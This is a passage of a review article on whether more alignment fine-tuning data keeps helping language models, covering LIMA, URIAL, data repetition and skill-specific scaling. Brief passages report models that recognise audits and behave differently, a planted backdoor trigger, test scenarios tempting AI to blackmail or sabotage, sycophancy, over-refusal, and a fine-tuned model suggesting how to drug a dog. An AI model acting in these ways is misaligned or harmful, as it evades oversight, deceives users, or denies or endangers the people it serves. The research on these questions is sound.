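# Does more alignment fine-tuning data keep helping? Small curated sets, plateaus and declines

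## Alignment fine-tuning data and how its effect is measured

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of general text, and so acquires language, facts and considerable skill. The resulting base model mostly just continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, because web pages contain both patterns. The second stage, alignment fine-tuning, trains the model further on far less data so that it follows instructions and behaves as its developers intend.

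Researchers disagree about how much data the second stage needs. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *LIMA* that 1,000 carefully chosen examples can provide most of the stage's benefit. The makers of Olmo 3, an open model, used more than two million, according to Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. The answer determines where developers should put their effort. If gains continue into the millions, it makes sense to produce examples in bulk, even though nobody will read most of them. If gains stop after a few thousand, people can read and debate every example, and a single bad one matters more. Adding data may also do harm.

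### Supervised fine-tuning and preference training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given responses to given prompts. One example from the *LIMA* set has the title of a how-to article as its prompt, "How to cook an omelette?", and the body of the article as its response. Training adjusts the model's weights so that each token of the response becomes more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. In symbols, it minimises the loss

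$$-\big[\log p(y_1 \mid x) + \log p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log p(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})\big]$$

where x is the prompt, y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the response, and p is the probability that the model gives to each token in view of everything before it. The loss is small when the model would probably have written the response anyway. Plain SFT contains only things to imitate. The one way to tell the model that a response is bad is to leave it out.

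Preference training adds contrast by using preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt with the better one marked. For example, a prompt might ask whether it is safe to mix bleach and vinegar to clean a bath. The preferred response warns that the mixture gives off chlorine gas and suggests using one product alone. The rejected response recommends the mixture as a stronger cleaner. Developers usually run preference training after SFT. The survey *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data* (Szep, Rueckert and colleagues, 2024) reports that models trained on preferences without SFT first tend to learn poorly from them and to invent more facts.

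In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the marks first train a reward model, a separate network that learns to score preferred responses above rejected ones. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and works on the pairs themselves, by minimising

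$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one, π_θ is the model being trained, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, σ is a function that maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to π_ref. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only single responses, each marked good or bad, not pairs.

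The choice among such formulas seems to matter little. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ran about 240 controlled training runs on models of up to seven billion parameters and estimated that the loss function had an effect of around one percentage point, compared with roughly 50 for model size. A finding about data that was obtained with one variant of DPO therefore probably applies to similar variants. Applying a finding from SFT to preference training is riskier, since Li found a gap of about ten points between broad training approaches.

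### Units of data

A study may measure its data in examples, pairs, tokens, or epochs (full passes over the data), and there is no fixed rate for converting between these units. The 1,000 *LIMA* examples contain about 750,000 tokens, and a full training run went over them 15 times, so the model processed some 11 million tokens. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of safety training, used one set of about 10,000 transcripts with 30 million tokens. That set has ten times as many examples as *LIMA* and forty times as many tokens. The study also used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on machine-written articles and stories, and for which tokens are the only natural unit.

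Datasets with the same number of examples can contain very different numbers of tokens. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models on 5,000 examples from each of four business tasks and found that the number of response tokens per example differed by a factor of 18 to 23. Loss improved less over the starting model on the datasets with longer responses. Because there were only four datasets, each from a different task, it is hard to separate the effect of response length from that of task difficulty.

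Lagasse, Kierans and colleagues (2025), in *A Scaling Law for Token Efficiency in LLM Fine-Tuning*, came closer to isolating length. They drew subsets of about 11,550 tokens from a single dataset for detecting gender bias. An average of 171 long examples gave 27.8% accuracy, and 455 short ones gave 29.4%. They call the composition of the data decisive, a strong claim given that the gap was 1.6 points and the models had a billion parameters or fewer. Still, the result suggests that the total number of tokens doesn't fully describe a dataset.

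Preference pairs are also hard to compare with SFT examples by count. A pair contains two responses and a single judgement, while an SFT example gives the model a target at every token of the response, so ten thousand of each differ in the amount of text and the kind of information they contain.

### Measures of the effect

The cheapest measure is the training loss formula applied to examples that researchers have held back, known as validation loss. It can mislead badly. O'Neill and colleagues trained models for one, two, four and eight passes over 5,000 examples and scored them in three ways:

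| Measure | What happened with more passes |
|---|---|
| Validation loss | Best at about two passes, then worse in every run |
| Score from a judge model on the trained task | Steady or rising up to eight passes |
| IFEval, a test of simple, checkable instructions | Lower in about half the runs; in one, down from 0.73 at two passes to 0.34 at eight |

Depending on the measure, extra training on the same data was harmful, harmless or mildly useful. The judge's score is somewhat suspect because O'Neill and colleagues had refined the training examples until they passed that same judge. Loss can still be useful, since lower loss went with better judged quality when they held the model, dataset and method fixed and varied only settings such as the learning rate.

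Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions with known answers that a model gets right. It is objective and easy to repeat, but it depends on how a model answers as well as what it knows. Kopiczko and colleagues trained models on long worked solutions and tested them on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. After one pass over the data, a model finished only 24% of its answers within the length limit, compared with about 89% after 32 passes. An unfinished answer scores nothing, whatever the model knows, so part of the rise in accuracy came from learning to finish.

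Researchers often use a win rate to evaluate responses to open-ended requests, which have no answer key. Two models respond to the same prompt, and a person or a judge model (a language model used to grade others) picks the better response. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which its response is picked. On a sample of 50 comparisons, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time, close to the 82% at which crowd workers agreed with each other. A win rate depends on the opponent, though, and Szep and colleagues list verbosity among the superficial cues that preference-trained models exploit.

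The obvious measure of safety is the rate of harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. Because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, evaluators also need the rate of over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses because they resemble harmful ones. In Anthropic's coding tests related to cybersecurity, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but it also over-refused more. Test size also matters. Zhou and colleagues checked safety on 30 sensitive prompts, so one changed answer moves the rate by more than three points.

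Multi-turn behavioural audits test for behaviour that single requests miss because it appears only over a long exchange or when a model can use tools. Petri is an open-source tool for such audits that Anthropic released in October 2025 and later handed to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. A researcher writes a short "seed" instruction describing a situation to explore. An auditor model then plans a scenario and converses with the target model over many turns, simulating any tools the scenario needs, and a judge model scores the transcript on several dimensions. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* comes with more than 170 seeds.

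A model may recognise that an audit is a test and behave differently. Anthropic researchers found signs of such awareness in some audit runs, and acknowledged that picking transcripts without visible signs does not rule out subtler forms. The newest version of Petri has an add-on that runs the audit with a model's real system prompt and surrounding software, which should make the test harder to recognise.

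A good evaluation combines several of these measures and keeps some of them out of the training process. For example, when Anthropic had its model Claude devise fixes for ten alignment failures, it tested the fixes on the target benchmarks, on benchmarks Claude had not seen, on general capabilities and on Petri.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, turns the measurement around. Instead of fixing the data and recording the score, Canale fixes a safety target and counts the examples or computation needed to reach it. For a risk r and a model of size N, the proposed law for this burden is

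$$B_r(N) = a_r N^{\alpha_r}$$

An exponent α below 1 means that the burden grows more slowly than model size. In a pilot on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the exponent was about −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky stated dispositions. The result for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was inconclusive. Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off bad behaviour. Training that used the known trigger removed the backdoor with between 128 and 256 examples, but general safety training without that knowledge left it in place at four of five model sizes. An estimate of how many examples alignment needs should therefore specify the failure and what the trainers know about it.

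### Three shapes of curve

To see the effect of data volume, researchers train the same model on increasingly large datasets and plot a measure against dataset size, usually with size on a logarithmic scale.

More data may keep helping. Kutasov and colleagues tested models in fictional scenarios that tempt an AI to blackmail, sabotage or frame someone, and the rate of misaligned behaviour fell from about 3% to about 1% as training data grew from about 29 million to 85 million tokens. Gains can continue even as returns shrink. Szep and colleagues describe gains from preference data as roughly logarithmic, so each doubling adds a similar amount and each example adds less than the one before.

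The curve may reach a plateau, a range in which added data brings no measurable gain. A small test or a coarse grading scale can make the curve look flat when performance is still improving slowly.

Performance may also fall as data grows beyond some amount. In a study of mathematical reasoning, Kopiczko and colleagues trained one base model for 32 passes over solutions written by a weak teacher model. Going from 200 to 800 solutions lowered the share of test problems that the model solved in at least one of several attempts from 54.0% to 49.5%. With solutions from a stronger teacher, the same increase raised the share from 51.0% to 63.0%, so the effect of adding data depended on what the examples contained.

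*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the paper behind Anthropic's ten fixes, gives training-set sizes for 1,449 candidate methods and finds that the better ones did not use more data. The methods also differed in objective, filtering and settings, so this comparison does not give a data curve for any one method and leaves open whether more data would have helped it.

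### Three meanings of "more data"

People use "more data" to mean three different things, and the evidence for each differs. Suppose a developer has 1,000 examples in which a model declines to help make weapons. The developer could add 1,000 more refusals of the same sort, or train the model on the original 1,000 again. The developer could also add 1,000 examples about medical advice, tool use and long conversations, which would widen the set's coverage, meaning how many of the situations and skills that matter are included.

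O'Neill and colleagues tripled the number of fresh examples within a single task, from 5,000 to 15,000. Validation loss fell by about 20% on one task and 8% on another, with little difference between model sizes.

*Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024) found, in artificial experiments with symbols, that adding distinct instructions helped more than adding examples of each instruction when the total number of examples was fixed. *Only-IF* (2024) adds that the instructions must differ in substance. It trained models on rules about strings with a narrow structure, such as runs of repeated characters or mirrored patterns, and tested them on less constrained strings. Models trained on 500 or fewer instructions never generalised. Larger sets helped, but they helped less when the patterns were narrower. Both studies used toy tasks for better control, so the size of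 the effect in real assistant data remains an open question.

Two careful studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether repeating training examples works better than adding new ones. Kopiczko and colleagues held the number of training updates constant and found that 128 passes over 400 worked solutions beat one pass over 51,200 by 12 to 26 percentage points. O'Neill and colleagues also matched the amount of training, but found that fresh examples beat repeated ones in every comparison.

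Much of the conflict comes from differences in measurement. O'Neill and colleagues based their conclusion on validation loss. Validation loss also got worse with repetition in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, but accuracy on the reasoning tests improved. To check for side effects, Kopiczko and colleagues used a multiple-choice knowledge test and found less damage from repetition than from fresh data, while O'Neill and colleagues used IFEval and found that instruction-following declined. Both results can be true, since a model can keep its knowledge while becoming less reliable at following format instructions.

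Repeating training data helps only up to a point, even on reasoning tasks. With the number of updates fixed, the smallest model that Kopiczko and colleagues tested reached 29.1% accuracy after eight passes over the data and 12.4% after 128. In preference training, the best stopping point can come before the end of the first pass. Szep and colleagues cite models that peaked after about 23,000 samples, before training had covered the whole dataset.

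## The case that about a thousand well-chosen examples are enough

Before 2023, researchers who taught language models to follow instructions mostly tried to use as many examples as they could. They took existing datasets for tasks such as summarisation and question answering, and used templates to turn each item into an instruction with an answer. *LIMIT* (Jha, Havens and colleagues, 2023) reports that one such collection, FLANv2, has more than 15 million examples from 1,836 tasks. Training on these collections consistently raised benchmark scores, so researchers had little reason to use fewer examples.

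A strong base model can already write a good answer to most questions, but pretraining doesn't teach it to prefer good answers to bad ones. Zhou and colleagues proposed that alignment mostly supplies this preference. Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which of the formats it has already seen to use with people. Learning to choose among formats takes much less information than learning chemistry or French, so a small number of consistent examples should be enough.

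Large datasets might even make fine-tuning less effective. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) restates the argument for small curated sets and adds that much of the text in large collections carries little signal or pushes the model in the wrong direction, which dilutes the effect of the good examples.

### LIMA

Zhou and colleagues tested the hypothesis by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on exactly 1,000 examples. They used SFT without preference training. They wanted prompts that varied as much as possible and responses that all sounded like the same helpful assistant.

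| Source | Examples | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology forums | 200 | Top answers to highly rated questions, filtered for length and style |
| Stack Exchange, other forums | 200 | Same filters |
| wikiHow | 200 | How-to articles from a spread of categories |
| Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 | Popular stories and poems, picked by hand |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | One example from each of 50 writing tasks, some lightly edited |
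| The researchers themselves | 200 | Prompts from their own interests, with answers in a uniform tone |

The researchers kept a Stack Exchange answer only if it had a score of at least 10, was between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long, and did not use the first person or refer to other answers. They also chose the final model by hand from versions saved between the fifth and tenth passes over the data, based on responses to 50 further prompts, so the method used a little more human judgement than went into the 1,000 examples.

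Crowd workers then compared LIMA with five other models on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%. LIMA's response was judged equal or better in 46% of cases against Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against OpenAI's DaVinci003, all in their April 2023 versions.

Those other models are long obsolete, and they differed from LIMA in their base models as well as their fine-tuning. The comparison with Alpaca 65B is more useful because it and LIMA started from the same base model. Zhou and colleagues trained Alpaca 65B on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, and crowd workers still tended to prefer LIMA. But the two datasets differed in quality and style as well as size.

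The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's responses themselves. They rated 50% excellent and found that 12% failed to do what the prompt asked. Most of these prompts resembled some training example in format, so the researchers also looked at responses to 20 prompts that did not. Of these, 45% were excellent and 20% failed. The samples are too small to tell whether the model did worse on unfamiliar requests.

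Safety was the weakest part. The training set included 13 toxic or malicious prompts, paired with partial or full refusals that explained why. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six out of ten of those with malicious intent. It did worse when the intent was implicit. When one user wanted something to slip into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, the model suggested Benadryl and explained how to give it.

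In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 models on the LIMA data and gave them openly harmful requests. Fine-tuning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average harm score from 3.84 to 4.63, while Meta's own chat version scored 1.00. The score probably rose because nearly all the LIMA examples show an assistant doing what the user asks. A thousand examples can teach a model a general manner of responding but still leave out something as important as refusing harmful requests.

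### The three ablations

To find out why so few examples worked, Zhou and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that change one ingredient of the training data at a time. They used a smaller LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, sampled five responses to each test prompt, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo grade each response for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

To test the effect of diversity, the researchers trained one model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers and another on 2,000 wikiHow articles. Both sources are well written, but every wikiHow prompt is a "how to" question. The model trained on Stack Exchange scored significantly higher. The researchers acknowledge that the two sites also differ in other ways.

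To test the effect of quality, they compared training on the same 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers with training on 2,000 unfiltered ones. The filtered set scored about half a point higher, a large gap on a six-point scale. The filters removed short answers and chatty first-person ones as well as poorly rated ones, so the experiment measured the combined effect of quality, length and style.

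To test the effect of quantity, they repeatedly doubled the number of filtered answers they trained on, up to 16 times the smallest set, but the score stayed flat.

This last result supports the practical conclusion that if a developer has a few thousand good forum answers, collecting more from the same forums may be a waste of effort. It is much weaker evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis predicts that a small set will be enough, but a small set could be enough on this test for other reasons.

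The grader scored helpfulness, which depends heavily on how a response reads. The model could learn that from the smallest sample, which left little room for larger samples to raise the score. If the larger samples had also made the model better at algebra, for example, the improvement would not have shown in the scores unless the test prompts often called for algebra. To show that fine-tuning leaves ability unchanged, researchers would need to measure ability directly and add examples that could plausibly improve it. Here every added example came from the same source, so the experiment did not test whether data that widened the set's coverage would help.

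A small experiment on conversation gives the hypothesis better support. None of the 1,000 examples contained a dialogue, and in six of ten live conversations LIMA failed to follow the instructions within three exchanges. The researchers then added 30 dialogues and retrained the model from the start. The share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues can't teach a model how conversation works in general, so the model must already have had most of the skill. The evidence is still limited because it comes from ten conversations that the researchers graded themselves.

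### Small sets on other models and tests

LIMA's evaluation relied almost entirely on human and model judgments of open-ended responses. Jha and colleagues tested whether models fine-tuned on small sets also do well on traditional benchmarks. They fine-tuned two open models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, on the LIMA data, on instruction datasets of 56,000 to 59,000 examples, and on random samples of those larger datasets. They then tested each model on 34 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and reading, and had GPT-4 judge its responses to LIMA's 300 test prompts.

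On the benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model did as well with 5,000 random examples as with all 59,300, and the 30-billion-parameter model did as well with 1,000 as with all 56,200. The LIMA data did worse. It contains few of the short factual questions that benchmarks use.

GPT-4, by contrast, preferred the LIMA-trained 30B model to the one trained on the full instruction dataset 60.7% of the time, and to the one trained on 1,000 random instructions 79.5%. LIMA-trained models wrote longer answers with more bullet points, and Jha and colleagues concede that this style alone may explain GPT-4's preference.

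Mixing the two kinds of data mostly removed the conflict. The 7B model trained on 5,000 instructions plus the LIMA examples scored close to the one trained on the full dataset on benchmarks, and it won 65.1% of comparisons with the LIMA-only model when GPT-4 was the judge. The 30B model trained on 1,000 instructions plus LIMA also scored nearly as well on benchmarks as the one trained on the full dataset, and it won 46.7% of comparisons with its LIMA-only counterpart. Jha and colleagues concluded that a dataset's make-up matters more than its size.

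The researchers' figures suggest that dataset size still mattered for open-ended responses. Against the same LIMA-trained opponent, the 30B model won 39.3% of comparisons after training on all 56,200 instructions and 20.5% after training on 1,000 of them. Benchmark scores stayed flat over this range. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the gap in win rates could be noise.

The random samples also cast some doubt on the "well-chosen" half of the claim, because they weren't selected for quality. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, found something similar on a much larger scale. They trained 1,070 models, using twelve base models of around 7 billion parameters and ten datasets. For three of the base models, they compared 1,000 random examples with 20,000 and found no consistent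 gain in accuracy from the larger sets. But with 1,000 examples from each dataset, the carefully curated LIMA set had no substantial advantage over Alpaca and UltraChat, which AI models wrote.

In their experiments, the best predictor of improvement was how predictable the training text already was to the base model. This fits the hypothesis rather well, since the most useful examples required the least new learning. It gives less support to the idea that a developer needs expert curators. Most of the tests had answer keys, though, and careful curation may matter more for tone and judgement than for exam questions. Other researchers have argued for small sets after filtering existing data (AlpaGasus) or for mathematical reasoning (LIMO and s1).

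Meta took a similar approach with Llama 2. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that many third-party SFT examples lacked diversity and quality. Meta set aside millions of them, paid annotators to write new ones, and saw results improve notably. It stopped at 27,540 examples and cited LIMA as a similar finding. Quality, source and quantity all changed together, so the improvement can't be attributed to the smaller number alone, and 27,540 is still far more than 1,000.

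The developers also compared 180 human-written responses with ones from the fine-tuned model and found that the model's were often just as good. They therefore moved annotators to preference data and collected more than 1.4 million comparisons. Their reward models were still becoming more accurate as the last of this data was added. *Llama 2* is thus evidence for a modest SFT set followed by an enormous preference set, which differs from LIMA's approach. Lambert (2025) likewise writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many early papers tried to approximate preference training with a little instruction tuning, but that later work repeatedly found developers could not easily do without the preference stage.

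### Alignment by prompting alone

If alignment only selects a style, a prompt that demonstrates the style should be enough to align a base model without any training. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured how far aligned models depart from their base models, then tested this prediction.

In one study, researchers had an aligned model write a response, always using its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the response so far, then checked how highly it ranked the aligned model's token. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, that token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed most were largely related to style and safety, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and the difference was greatest near the start of a response.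 Factual content was mostly the same.

This is direct evidence that the two models share their knowledge, but the percentages understate the effect of alignment. At every position, the base model saw the aligned model's preceding words, and almost any competent model will continue refusing once a response opens with an apology and a refusal. The method also counts every changed token equally, even though a change at the start can decide whether a model helps with a dangerous request and a changed comma usually matters little.

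Lin and colleagues then wrote a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens, called URIAL. It describes a helpful and harmless assistant and gives three example questions with warm, well-organised answers. In one, the user asks how to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer offers sympathy and better ways to respond. On a set of 1,000 test prompts that Lin and colleagues put together, two of the three base models given this prompt did better than their fine-tuned versions.

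In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the comparison on MT-Bench and included stronger models. MT-Bench is a set of two-turn conversations that a judge model scores from 1 to 10. Each cell in the table gives the score with URIAL, then the score of the developer's fine-tuned version.

| Base model | Lin and colleagues' test (1–5) | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn |
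|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.33 / 4.47 | 5.75 / 7.14 | 3.91 / 5.91 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 4.63 / 4.44 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.74 / 4.67 | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | not tested | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | not tested | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 |

Prompting still did well on first turns with the two models for which the original study's results had favoured it. It fell behind on the newer models, and far behind on second turns. Part of the second-turn problem is that each of URIAL's examples contains only one exchange. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, the second-turn score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44. They also found that some of URIAL's success came from its text-generation settings. With those settings and no examples, one base model scored 6.61, compared with 7.00 with the full prompt.

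Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same data, using from 3 to 4,000 examples. With high-quality examples, the two performed almost equally well on the first turn of a conversation, but fine-tuning was clearly better on the second. This partly supports the small-set view, since a few demonstrations helped a lot whether they were used for prompting or fine-tuning. But adding demonstrations to the prompt stopped helping after 10 to 30, when the prompted models still performed worse than the developers' fine-tuned models. Lin and colleagues expected that coding, mathematics and interactive agents would still need fine-tuning, and these are now much of what developers want from a model.

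### Later tests of the hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis is hard to test as stated, because "knowledge" and "format" can be defined to fit almost any result. Chen and colleagues used a strict definition, counting as superficial anything a model can gain by changing only its final layer, which turns its internal state into a choice of token. They trained a new final layer for Llama 2 base models to imitate the matching chat models, and left the rest of each model unchanged.

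This was enough to remove all harmful and toxic responses on their tests, but it recovered an average of only 58% of the chat models' gain in grade-school mathematics, and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. For example, when asked for the cost of some pastries, the altered model set out the calculation in neat steps like the chat model, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model correctly got $694. On this definition, refusing openly harmful requests is mostly superficial, but reliable arithmetic is not.

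Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, see no reason to limit "superficial" to the last layer. They measure how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P} \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

Here T is the task, δ is the score to reach, θ is the model's weights, and P is a computer program that can use those weights. The complexity C is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the score. The program might contain a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or some extra weights, so evidence from prompting and from small datasets can both be expressed in bits. In these terms, the hypothesis is that a pretrained model makes C small for many tasks that would be complex without it.

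Without adaptation, three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on grade-school mathematics. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. The best instruction-following scores required a little over a megabyte, still far less than the terabytes of pretraining data.

However, finding a short program may still take a lot of data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it, and a compact set of extra weights may come from training on a large dataset. Their definition also allows more data to keep raising the score, which is how they answer criticism such as that in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024). This version of the hypothesis is easier to defend, but it no longer implies that a thousand examples are enough.

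They also compared base models with fully post-trained ones. Post-training made high scores reachable with far shorter programs, as expected if it draws out existing abilities. It also raised the best reachable score. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the best score in mathematics rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, though the post-training data included the training examples for that benchmark, which may explain some of the rise. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) allows that SFT can draw out what a model already does, and that good enough demonstrations may also teach it behaviour it would not have produced by itself.

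The newest test, *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), compared six base models with their post-trained versions using probes, simple classifiers that read a property off a model's internal activations. Probes distinguished true from false statements containing a negation almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered poorly when asked, and post-training corrected them. The information came from pretraining, as the hypothesis predicts, but post-training changed whether answers were correct, not just their format.

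Post-training could also make answers worse. Laubrock asked the models whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. Probes again separated the two kinds well, but the models' own answers became less accurate on average after post-training. In a further experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements about news texts to a fine-tuning set. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages, which the added examples did not cover, it now tended to mistake human writing for AI writing and vice versa.

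## The case that more data keeps helping

Most of the evidence for small sets comes from people or judge models comparing answers to open-ended prompts. Researchers who favour larger sets object that these comparisons mostly measure style, which a model learns quickly. When they test a particular skill and add training examples of it, scores usually keep rising well past 1,000 examples.

### Style and skill at different data sizes

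Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx argue in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that more data keeps helping. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on one skill at a time, with 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, or as many as the dataset allowed.

| Skill | Training data | Full set | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | GSM8K training problems | 7,500 | GSM8K test problems |
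| Multi-step questions | SubQA | 2,700 | 100 held-out questions |
| Coding | StarCoder Self-Align | 10,000 | HumanEval+ |
| Following instructions | Conifer, with many constraints per prompt | 5,000 | IFEval |
| Following instructions | Dolly, with ordinary prompts | 15,000 | IFEval |

Scores rose with more data for every model on every skill. The researchers describe the curves with a power law, meaning that gains continue but shrink. Scores rose more steadily in mathematics, coding and multi-step questions than in following instructions. Because the GSM8K test might have leaked into the pretraining data, the researchers also tested the Llama 3 models on GSM1k, a newer set of similar problems, and saw the same trend.

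To see what the extra examples were fixing, they collected the wrong answers that Llama 3 models gave to mathematics and multi-step questions and had GPT-4o sort them by type of error. Formatting errors had mostly levelled off by 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full set. The 100-example model already wrote tidy sub-questions and clearly marked its result, so someone who only glanced at its work might have thought that training was finished.

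Raghavendra and colleagues also cite correlations, which are less convincing. For the 8-billion-parameter model in mathematics, total mistakes correlated slightly more strongly with reasoning errors (r² = 0.98) than with formatting errors (r² = 0.93). That difference is small, and the comparison covers only four models, one base model and three fine-tuned ones.

They fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the GSM8K version solved 46.5%, yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA version's responses 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K version's 0.24% of the time. A developer can therefore learn very little from a flat win rate about whether more data would improve mathematics. Both sets had 1,000 examples, though, so the differences reflect the content of the examples rather than their number.

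The rising curves have a weakness too. Every model made three passes over its data, so models with more examples also got more training. At the batch sizes listed for the smaller models, 100 examples meant about 150 updates and 7,500 examples meant about 1,400. LIMA used 15 passes, and Kopiczko and colleagues found that many passes over a few hundred worked solutions could beat one pass over a much larger set. Longer training on fewer examples might therefore have produced some of the same improvement.

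These curves also differ from the flat benchmark scores that Jha and colleagues and Harada and colleagues reported, probably because the teams added different kinds of data. The first two teams mostly added general instructions and tested knowledge and reasoning broadly, whereas Raghavendra and colleagues added more of exactly what they tested.

A further experiment tested whether fine-tuning affects how a model uses facts it learns later. The researchers wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ended. When the prompt supplied the relevant event, the base model answered 34% of the multi-step questions correctly. A version fine-tuned on the LIMA examples answered 48% correctly, and a version fine-tuned on multi-step questions about older facts answered 71%. Learning to behave like an assistant seems to account for part of the gain, and training on multi-step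 questions for the rest.

*Reformatted Alignment* (2024) reports a similar split between style and knowledge. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite responses from Alpaca's 52,000 examples in a layout suited to the task, such as an email with a clear subject line and a closing remark. For some factual tasks, they also supplied search results. About 30% of the responses changed substantially. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on versions of the dataset in which 5%, 10%, 20% or the full 30% of responses were rewritten and the rest were original.

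The 5% version, with about 2,600 rewritten responses, achieved 67% of the full version's gain in general alignment. Scores on two collections of reasoning and knowledge exams kept improving as the share of rewritten responses grew. These results fit the idea that a model learns style from few examples, but they don't show that a small dataset is enough, because every version had the same 52,000 examples. The full version's alignment gain was only 0.27 points on a combined score of roughly ten. Some rewritten responses also contained new facts from the web, so the rise in knowledge might reflect their content more than their number.

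The same researchers found that layout can also raise a skill score. When they rewrote the solutions to GSM8K's training problems without adding any problems, Llama 2 13B's accuracy rose from 46.8% to 56.6%. The rewritten solutions were more than twice as long on average, but the researchers concluded that organisation mattered more than length. Style and skill are therefore harder to separate than they appear from the error counts.

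More recent work on specialised subjects also finds no early plateau. Xu, Samia and Liu (2026), in *DS²-INSTRUCT*, used a large model to write training examples for fields such as finance, medicine and logic. When they fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 1,000 to 6,000 of these examples, scores on three benchmarks were still rising at 6,000. Part of the improvement over the base model came from learning to give a usable answer. The base model scored 8.6% on GPQA, a four-option science test on which guessing would get about 25%. But a model should learn to pick an option within the first thousand examples, so that can't easily explain the later gains. In a separate test on Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the larger models benefited less from the data.

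### The dispute over mathematical reasoning

In 2025 two teams reached high scores in competition mathematics with about a thousand examples each, even though a task that calls for long chains of reasoning ought to favour large datasets. One set was s1. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced the other in *LIMO* and argued that a model that has already learned enough mathematics in pretraining needs only a few demonstrations of how to use it.

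Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems. They discarded those that a 7-billion-parameter math model could solve in a few attempts, then kept only those that much stronger reasoning models often failed to solve. After balancing the topics, they had 817 problems. They collected solutions from people and from models such as DeepSeek-R1, and chose ones with long explanations of the hard steps and frequent checks of the work.

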